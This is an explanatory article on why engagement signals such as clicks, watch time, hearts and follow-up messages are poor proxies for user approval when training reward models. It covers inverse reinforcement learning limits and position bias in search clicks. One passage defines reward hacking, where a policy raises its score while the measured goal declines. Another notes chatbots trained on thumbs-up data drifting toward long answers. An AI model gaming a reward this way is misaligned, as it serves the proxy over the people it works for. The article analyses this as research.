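# Misreading engagement and user feedback as approval in learned reward models

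## How clicks, watch time and reactions become a reward

A reward model scores outputs, such as videos in a feed or replies from a chatbot, so that engineers can train or set another system to produce high-scoring ones. Many reward models learn from what users do. A click, a minute of watching or a heart under a message counts in favour of the output that prompted it, and similar outputs score higher next time. Approval here means what a person would endorse on reflection, knowing the relevant facts. The method goes wrong when users act for other reasons. People watch out of habit or distress, reply because they are angry, thank a chatbot out of politeness, rate an answer highly because they cannot see its mistake, and choose from whatever they are shown. A system that counts all of these actions as approval will deliver more of what prompted them.

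Companies rely on behavioural data because it is plentiful and they don't have to ask users for it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, described recommenders that passively track purchases, watching habits and browsing. They noted that such records include no direct statements from users about their preferences and little evidence of what they dislike. Drawing on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reported in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. This works by the companies' own measures. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Time spent doesn't show whether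 those users lost anything they wanted.

Engagement is any recorded use of an item, such as a click, a view, watch time, a comment, a reaction or a return visit. Behaviour that a company records in passing and treats as a judgement is called implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user chose to give, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Researchers use these terms loosely in borderline cases. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the heart that users can leave on replies from Meta's chatbot an implicit signal, though it is explicit by the definition above, because a user has to press and hold the message and then pick the heart.

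Ordinary chat can also supply implicit feedback. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on users' follow-up messages, which a grader classifies using a rubric. "Okay, next question" is neutral, while a follow-up that enthusiastically builds on the answer is positive. When a message is unclear, the rubric allows the grader to mark the exchange up or down based on the quality of the chatbot's answer, in which case the label no longer records anything the user did.

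All these readings rely on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. The alternative is stated preference, which is what people say they want. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) points out that stated preferences shift with the framing of the options and the moment of asking, and that nobody has a principled way to choose between today's answer and an average over the past year. Both kinds of data are therefore proxies, measurable quantities that engineers optimise in place of what matters.

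### From one viewing to the next recommendation

In a feed of short videos, the feed ranker is the policy, meaning the system whose behaviour engineers are optimising. When it shows a user a clip and the user watches to the end, the company stores a row of data with the user, the clip, the time of day and watched = 1. Once there are enough rows, engineers train a reward model to predict the watched value from the other entries. The ranker then sorts new clips by this prediction, which determines which clips users get the chance to watch and so which can be recorded as a 1 in future data. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the cycle as behaviour, data, algorithm, exposure and then behaviour again.

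Working systems predict many acts at once. X (2026) has published a description of its For You feed in which one model estimates the probability of fifteen actions for each post, among them liking, replying, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The feed then adds them up:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that data can improve, from its weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each act is worth. In the 2023 version, when X was still Twitter, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Because a furious reply and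 a grateful one earn the same points, the score can be wrong even when the forecast of replies is perfect.

Outsiders can check only part of how clicks, watch time and reactions become a reward. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each decision in the code that X released in 2025 from the finished timeline back to its sources. They found 13 places where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The components that rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

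In a chatbot, the item is a reply and the policy is the language model that writes it. Han and colleagues labeled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, trained a model to predict the label, and used its score as one of three rewards in further training, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Their general definition uses 0 for negative feedback, but in the data a 0 means only that the reply got no heart, so it doesn't distinguish a contented user who did nothing from an annoyed one. Unlike a feed's ranker, which has to pick from existing clips, a language model can write whatever scores well, even when the score is flawed.

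### Two ways to train the reward model

For yes/no labels the usual choice is a classifier, and engineers train it by minimising the binary cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ]

Each xᵢ is a record of a user, an item and its context, yᵢ is 1 if the act happened and 0 if it did not, N is the number of records, and p(xᵢ) is the predicted probability of the act. Training raises the prediction where the act happened and lowers it where it did not. Given plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when p(x) equals the true frequency of the act among records like x. For a model trained on watching, this is how often users watch, and the formula has no term for whether they approve.

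When the data come as comparisons, engineers usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [ exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) ]

Here r is the score, and the further a's score is above b's, the higher the probability the model assigns to a winning the comparison. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all recorded comparisons, with a as the winner and b as the loser. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Han and colleagues trained their helpfulness model this way, on pairs that expert annotators had compared.

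Engagement can also supply the comparison pairs. *ViCo* (2023), on generating comments for videos, builds them automatically from the number of likes on each comment, corrected for bias, and trains a reward model on them with a pairwise ranking loss. Human annotators largely agreed with the resulting scores, but they were judging which comment was more engaging, so their agreement is not evidence of approval.

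The last step is to optimise the policy. For language models the usual objective, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, set out, is the average score of what the policy produces, often less a penalty:

maximise E[ r(x) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this training, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty limits how strongly the policy can optimize the score, but it doesn't correct errors in the score. If the score rises while what it is meant to measure declines, researchers call the result reward hacking.

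### Three gaps between the record and the person

Users can give a post their attention without approving of it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) note in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user may reply to a post out of anger, click on it to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They add that some actions are better evidence of approval than others, and that a like is better than a click. YouTube acted on the same idea in 2012, when it moved from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues record that clicks fell at first while retention rose in the long run. Watch time measures attention more fully than clicks do, but people can still watch things they don't like. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards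 that they don't like them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. If users had only a reflective side, longer sessions would mean happier users, and revealed preference would hold up well. When users have both, a session can lengthen because the user is getting more out of the feed or because impulse is making more of the decisions. A platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare can therefore still go wrong by treating longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

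Wang and colleagues assume that a user performs a recorded act, such as copying a chatbot's answer, if and only if the user approves and also bothers to act. This sensibly avoids counting a satisfied reader who copies nothing as dissatisfied, but it excludes users who act without approving. The assumption may be close to true for copying a factual answer, but it is much less plausible for watching a video. Their experiments cannot test it, because the researchers generated the implicit feedback from existing ratings by the same rule.

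People can respond only to what a system shows them, and they respond more to what it shows prominently, a distortion called exposure bias. Their responses therefore don't show what they would have chosen from a wider set of options. The log records the same 1 for someone who watches the least bad of ten dull clips as for someone who finds exactly what they wanted. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...*, define revealed preferences as choices among the options people notice. They contrast these with considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

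The loop can magnify small chance differences. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants judged songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked them by earlier downloads. Songs that got an early lead became more visible and drew more downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between identical set-ups, and its quality, measured in a control condition, predicted its popularity poorly. Much of what a reward model learned from the downloads in any one set-up would therefore have reflected chance.

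People approve of content before they experience most of its consequences, so even sincere and careful approval may not match later benefit. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of entertainment, which may satisfy a short-term need while more informative material does more good over time. Tests inside companies show that results can depend on when they are measured. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active a month later but less active two years later. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected both cases, report that experiments before launch usually last one to two weeks. These figures measure use rather than benefit,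 so they are only indirect evidence about users' welfare, but they show that an effect can change sign after a typical test has ended, so early results can mislead.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on training chatbots from live use, reports that when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and then gives a concrete answer, people often give a thumbs-up only to the answer. Models trained to predict the thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the answer good.

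Asking users whether a clip was worth their time helps separate attention from approval, but it leaves the other gaps open. The answers cover only clips that the feed showed, and they come too early to capture what the viewing led to.

### One clip, two audiences

Some invented numbers show how the first of these problems, attention without approval, gets into the score. Suppose that people who approve of a clip watch it with probability 0.9. People who are hooked but do not want it also watch with probability 0.9, and indifferent people with probability 0.1. In a general audience the watch rate is

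0.20 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

and 0.18 of that 0.30 comes from people who approve. The table sets this beside a vulnerable audience with a different mix.

| | General audience | Vulnerable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 20% | 10% |
| Hooked, do not want it | 5% | 60% |
| Indifferent | 75% | 30% |
| Watch rate | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Watchers who approve | 60% | about 14% |

A classifier trained on watching, with unlimited data and no errors, will score the clip 0.30 for the general audience and 0.66 for the vulnerable one, even though approval is half as common in the vulnerable audience. Watching is also weaker evidence of approval in that audience. Someone who approves is only about 1.4 times as likely to watch as someone who doesn't, compared with six times as likely in the general audience (0.9 against 0.15).

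If a rival clip is added that half of each audience would watch, a feed that ranks by predicted watching will show the rival to the general audience and the original clip to the vulnerable one. Of every 1,000 vulnerable people shown the original, 660 will watch it, including 90 who approve of it and 540 who are hooked. In an A/B test, where users randomly get different versions of a product, the change would count as a success because watching went up.

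Differences of this kind between groups occur in practice and need not involve compulsion. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* observes that if older people read more slowly, time spent on a page will overstate their satisfaction. In the chatbot data behind *CharacterFlywheel*, the ratio of positive to negative labels varied so much between kinds of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the task without judging the reply.

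More viewing data would not reveal the mistake, because the forecast of 0.66 was correct. An audience in which 70% approve, 30% are indifferent and nobody is hooked would also watch at a rate of exactly 0.66, and about 95% of its watchers would approve.

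## The smoker who wants to quit: what behaviour can and cannot reveal

A model can predict correctly that someone will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what that person values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A shop's sales records look the same for this smoker as for a contented one, and viewing logs look the same for people who are hooked as for people who approve of what they watch.

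Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse version starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists and computer scientists arrived at similar mathematics from different directions. The largest real-world application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

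Methods of this kind need a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how people get from wants to actions. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q(action))

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and β sets how reliably they pick the best action. With two options, the formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. It treats mistakes as random, and as less likely the more reward they lose. Someone who reaches for a cigarette twenty times a day doesn't fit this pattern, so an observer using the formula will conclude that they like smoking.

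### Four explanations of one cigarette

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could conclude without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function contains what the person wants, and the planner is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including every bias and weakness. A pair is compatible with the person if

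planner(reward function) = observed behaviour

Many pairs pass this test for the smoker. The table gives four, with invented numbers, and counts not smoking as 0.

| How the smoker chooses | What smoking is worth to them | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option overall | +1 | Cheaper cigarettes |
| Looks only at the next few minutes | +1 now, −5 later | Support in quitting |
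| Always picks the worst option | −1 | Support in quitting |
| Smokes regardless of the rewards | 0 | Nothing in particular |

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Observed behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

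Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the harmless one that doubling every reward changes no choices. If a person always acts optimally, an observer can also rule out many rival reward functions by watching that person in new surroundings. But a smoker whose rewards are the reverse of a rational smoker's, and who always picks the worst option, will behave the same as the rational smoker in any surroundings.

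When a smoker says they want to quit or buys nicotine patches, that is behaviour too. A rational smoker who enjoys cigarettes, and also enjoys having friends think they are quitting, would do the same. Most people would find that explanation far-fetched and believe the smoker, and they would usually be right. But they are relying on an assumption about when people are sincere, which they didn't get from watching this smoker.

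A wrong guess can lead to high regret, which is the gap between the most reward available and the reward a course of action brings. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about corrupted reward signals to quantify this. If a helper knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle it

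When several theories fit the same data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. The theory that a person always picks the worst option seems contrived, so one might expect this preference to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested the idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that outputs its description.

Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into a pair that nobody would believe. One such pair awards 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the most points available at each moment. Another awards no points for anything, and its planner produces the behaviour regardless of reward. These pairs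 are almost as simple as any explanation can be, so a preference for simplicity favours them.

The pair that awards a point for whatever the person does is revealed preference in its purest form, and it implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. A feed that stores watched = 1 and uses the 1 as a reward comes close to making the same assumption.

Favouring simpler explanations also fails to separate what a person wants from the exact opposite. If we take the explanation a sensible observer would give, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer.

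These arguments depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations like flipping a sign. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if this argument about complexity is wrong, a reward function and its opposite would still be about equally simple.

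People nevertheless routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to err. They call these normative assumptions and think a machine will need some too. Under their result, it is still possible to infer wants from behaviour, but somebody has to supply the assumptions, because collecting more clicks won't provide them.

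*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known or someone can label them, then training a model to infer rewards from behaviour. That could work well where people agree on the labels. In the smoker's case, the obvious way to get a label is to ask the smoker, which brings back the problems of stated preferences.

### Modelling how people err

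Evans and colleagues made the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann later called for. Their simulated people can hold false beliefs and be inconsistent over time. The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. A person who discounts this way can make a plan and later abandon it without learning anything new.

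Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which beats going home, worth 0. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. The records show someone who pays for a gym and doesn't use it. An observer who assumes consistent planning has to treat either the purchase or the absence as a random slip.

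Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee this change of mind from people who don't. In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but predicts she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program starts with a range of possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and randomness, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them would probably have taken the observed route.

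In one test, the same person chose donuts twice and the cafe once. From these choices, the program assigned a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because the detour on the cafe trip looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them, give or take 7 points, thought the walker preferred the cafe. That is compatible with an even split, so it's weak evidence that people side with the program. It does suggest that people don't simply count choices, since counting would have favoured donuts two to one. The walker was a figure on a grid with no real tastes, so the test measures whether the program agrees with human judges, not whether it is accurate. Evans and colleagues name finding a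 better standard as a priority for further work.

Their other experiments show how much these interpretations depend on what people already know about Alice. When people had already watched her go to the cafe twice and knew that she was well informed, they rated temptation as the best explanation for the donuts. Without that history, people more often suggested that she preferred that donut shop or didn't know that a nearer one was open.

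We can understand someone's errors correctly and still not know what they want. Skalse and Abate proved that when people discount future rewards in any way other than the standard exponential one, their behaviour generally isn't enough to work out what would be best for them, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount.

People who are still finding out what they like pose a related problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners who are guaranteed only to do about as well as the best strategy in the long run. In general, an observer can learn which action such a learner prefers in each situation, but not how they rank the rest. That would be a serious limitation for a feed, which has to rank many items.

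### When the assumed error is the wrong one

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulations to compare an observer who knew what kind of irrationality a person had with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model damaged the observer's inferences far more than changing the kind of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. An observer who assumes they can see both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better.

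Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). If a shopper buys the product in flashy packaging because they had no way to judge the cheaper one, a robot that overlooks this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot wrongly counts many better things among the person's options, treats the actual choice as the worst of them, and infers the opposite of what the person wants. A company that interprets clicks without accounting for what else was on the screen risks similar errors.

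Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors an observer can make in the standard behavioural models and still draw the right conclusions. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee of finding the best course of action if the assumption is even slightly wrong. An observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find it, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. The smoker who wants to quit fails this condition, because they smoke more often than they refrain.

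Behavioural models are never exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in them stay small. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a result in each direction. For tasks with continuous actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction is artificial, because the person departs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to record. Under a further condition, they showed that the error stays in proportion:

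expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between actual and assumed behaviour

The condition, called strong log-concavity, is roughly that once an action starts to become less attractive as a reward rises, further increases don't make it attractive again. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, but they found the predicted pattern in simulations of people who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control.

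The researchers also tested the result on 10 people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed skilled play would therefore misjudge the location of the landing pad, the only thing the observer had to infer. The error shrank as the researchers made the assumed player more like an imitation of the real ones. This is encouraging for games in which everybody has the same known aim. We can infer little about the smoker from it, because the players' aim was never in doubt and the mathematics is based on the assumption that the data fit only one reward function.

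Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. If one reward function assigns smoking +0.001 and another assigns it −0.001, the numbers are very close, but maximising them leads to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead compare reward functions by how they rank courses of action. They proved that an arbitrarily small mistake about how much a person discounts the future can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward by this measure.

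For example, suppose an observer believes that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. A reward function could give 990 points for entering some situation and subtract 1,000 one step later. To this observer the two cancel, since 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The observer therefore expects the same behaviour with or without them and can't rule them out. If the true factor is 0.98, the penalty counts for only 980, and entering the situation is worth 10 points. Scaling up the reward and penalty together would make this discrepancy arbitrarily large.

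These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions might remove some of them. Hong and colleagues may well be right that improving a fairly good model usually helps. But a company that treats every minute of watching as approval doesn't have a fairly good model of a compulsive viewer. Even Hong and colleagues' favourable result guarantees little when the gap between actual and assumed behaviour is large.

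### When longer sessions are good or bad for the user

Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive side of the feed user in their model system 1 and the reflective side system 2. They treat only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

The user sees one item after another. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q, called the span of the content. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, which is how the model represents diminishing returns. Each item also takes up time the user could spend elsewhere, which is worth W. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, called the moreishness of the content, and when one does, system 2 can't end the session.

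A session therefore has a stretch that the user wants and sometimes a stretch that they don't. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W per item. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items and loses W per item. Adding the two parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

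| Content | Moreishness p | Span q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harder to stop | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose the platform A/B tests the second and third rows against the first. Both changes lengthen sessions by half, from two items to three, but one makes the user 50% better off and the other 50% worse off.

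More detailed records of session length wouldn't necessarily help either, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, as long as the user still visits. For example, sessions average 2.25 items whether p = 0.2 and q = 0.5 or p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, but utility is 1.75 in the first case and only 0.25 in the second.

The last row of the table is also a tipping point. If moreishness rises any further, expected utility becomes negative and the user quits, so average session length drops from four items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts abruptly. The model is too optimistic about the smoker, though, because it assumes that System 2 always controls whether to start a session. Under that assumption, nobody returns day after day to something they expect to leave them worse off. The model also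 leaves out habit formation, in which past use changes what a person wants later.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to stop consuming may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v starts at 2 and rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 increase in p, with q fixed at 1/2. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens sessions from two items to three and raises utility from 2 to 3. Raising it further to 0.75 lengthens sessions to five items but lowers utility to 2. If a platform started with a low p and raised it, engagement and welfare would at first rise together, but its engagement figures would not show when welfare began to fall.

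Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. The second can happen even when system 1 plays no part. A short instructional video might have v = 3 and q = 1/2, which gives two items and a utility of 4. A drawn-out series keeps the user longer because it takes longer to give them what they came for. With v = 1.5 and q = 3/4, it gives four items and a utility of 2.

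Maximising engagement serves the user well when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value per item. If moreishness never exceeds a, and value always lies within b of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

2b × (session length with the best content) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

compared with the best the platform could have offered. Suppose the best content is the starting point in the table, with sessions of two items and a utility of 2. With a = 0.1, b = 0.05 and v₀ = 2, the loss is at most about 0.43, so a platform that maximised engagement would still give the user a utility of at least 1.57. To know whether its content meets these conditions, the platform needs evidence beyond session length, such as return visits or surveys, or users' own answers about particular posts, which researchers later collected on Twitter.

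## Search clicks: being shown first mistaken for being relevant

In web search, researchers could check clicks against other evidence by recording where people looked and asking independent judges which results were best. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) did both in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* to find out whether engineers could treat each click as an endorsement of the page, as some earlier systems had.

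The researchers asked students at Cornell University to answer ten questions using Google, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. An eye-tracker recorded fixations, the pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in most of what they read. The first phase produced usable recordings from 29 students, who all saw Google's own ranking. The second phase produced usable recordings from 16, of whom six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse order. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected a change. Separately, judges ranked the results' summaries by how promising they looked.

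In the first phase, students looked at the top two summaries about equally often but clicked the top one far more. This could be because Google put the better result first, so the researchers compared clicks with the judges' preferences in the second phase. The table counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the top result | Clicked only the second |
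|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Top | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | Top | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The better result won 34 out of 36 times at the top but only 9 out of 24 times in second place. If order had no influence, it would have done equally well in either place. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because people seem to rely on the search engine to put the best result first. The difference is large, but the counts come from only 11 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

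The students paid some attention to what the results said. When the results were shown in reverse order, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. But the students also settled for results that the judges considered worse. A click therefore depends on the result itself, its position, and what else is on the page.

### Learning from skipped results

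A click is more informative as a comparison between results. Students mostly read from the top down, and before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks the third has therefore probably chosen it over both, despite the tendency to trust higher-ranked results.

Joachims and colleagues tested a rule that prefers a clicked result to every unclicked result above it. In the first phase, the rule agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Swapping or reversing the results didn't significantly reduce the rule's accuracy. Another rule, which prefers a clicked result to an unclicked one just below it, agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time in the first phase, but much of that agreement came from Google's ranking. This second rule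 would have scored 62.4% even if people had always clicked the top result without reading anything.

Comparisons between clicked and skipped results are also biased. A click on the top result yields no comparison. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that these comparisons can only favour a lower result over a higher one, so a ranker trained on them tends to reverse the existing order.

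### How a ranker confirms its own past choices

The 2016 paper starts from a simple account of clicking, called the examination model. A user clicks on a result if they examine it and find it relevant:

P(click) = P(examined, given the position) × P(relevant)

Suppose that users always examine position one and examine position five with probability 0.2. Result A is in position one, and 30% of users would find it relevant. Result B is in position five, and 60% would find it relevant. Over 1,000 searches, the expected clicks are

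A: 1,000 × 1 × 0.3 = 300

B: 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 120

A ranker trained on raw clicks will keep A on top. The next 1,000 searches will produce similar counts, and the engineers will have twice as much evidence for the wrong order. If B had started on top, it would have received 600 clicks and A only 60, and the same ranker would have kept B there.

Joachims and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations, using search results that human judges had graded for Yahoo. Giving a ranker more raw clicks barely improved it. A ranker trained on corrected clicks kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on the judges' grades.

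### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Their correction is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the probability that the user examined that position. Writing e for that probability and r for the probability of relevance, the average corrected click is

E[click / e] = (e × r) / e = r

so the position cancels out.

| Result | Position | Chance of examination | Clicks | Corrected clicks |
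|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 300 | 300 / 1 = 300 |
| B | 5 | 0.2 | 120 | 120 / 0.2 = 600 |

Dividing by the 1,000 searches gives 0.3 and 0.6, the true chances of relevance, and B moves to the top. Each click on B counts five times because, for every user who examined it, four others didn't. The method also doesn't require interpreting missing clicks, which could mean that the user rejected the result or never saw it.

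Engineers still have to estimate how often users examine each position, and ordinary logs may not contain enough information to do so. Suppose A only ever appears in position one and B in position five, where B's click rate is 0.12. That rate fits an examination rate of 0.2 for position five and a relevance of 0.6 for B, but it fits 0.4 and 0.3, or 1 and 0.12, equally well. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) stress this ambiguity and train a model to output a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of the single estimate that earlier methods gave.

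Separating position from relevance is similar to separating the smoker's wants from weaknesses, but here an experiment can help. If engineers move A from position one to position five in a random sample of searches, its click rate falls from 0.30 to 0.06. Since A hasn't changed, users must examine position five 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 times as often as position one. Without such swaps, engineers can sometimes compare similar results that appeared in different positions. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) proved that this can approximately separate position from relevance in a related model, provided that similar results link all the positions.

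The correction relies on several assumptions:

- Examination depends only on position. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, object that this usually means assuming an average user, when people differ in how they search and browse. They propose a version of the correction that takes differences between users into account.
- Users have some chance of examining every relevant result. If nobody ever sees a result, it gets no clicks to correct.
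- The estimated chances of examination are about right. If engineers put position five at 0.5, B's corrected count is 240 and it wrongly stays below A. In the simulations, overestimating small chances like this was usually still better than no correction, but underestimating them could do harm.
- Once a user has examined a result, its position no longer affects whether they click.

The eye-tracking results contradict the last assumption, since students looked at the top two results about equally often and still favoured the top one. Clicks on irrelevant results do no lasting harm if they are equally likely in every position, but trust makes them more likely at the top. Suppose half of the users who find A irrelevant click on it anyway because it comes first. A then gets 650 clicks and stays ahead of B's corrected 600. A swap experiment would pick up some of this effect, but trust adds proportionally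 more clicks to poor results than to good ones, so a single correction for each position cannot remove it. In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) try to correct both biases by penalising a model when its relevance estimates still contain information about bias. They report better rankings on standard benchmarks, especially when position and trust interact strongly.

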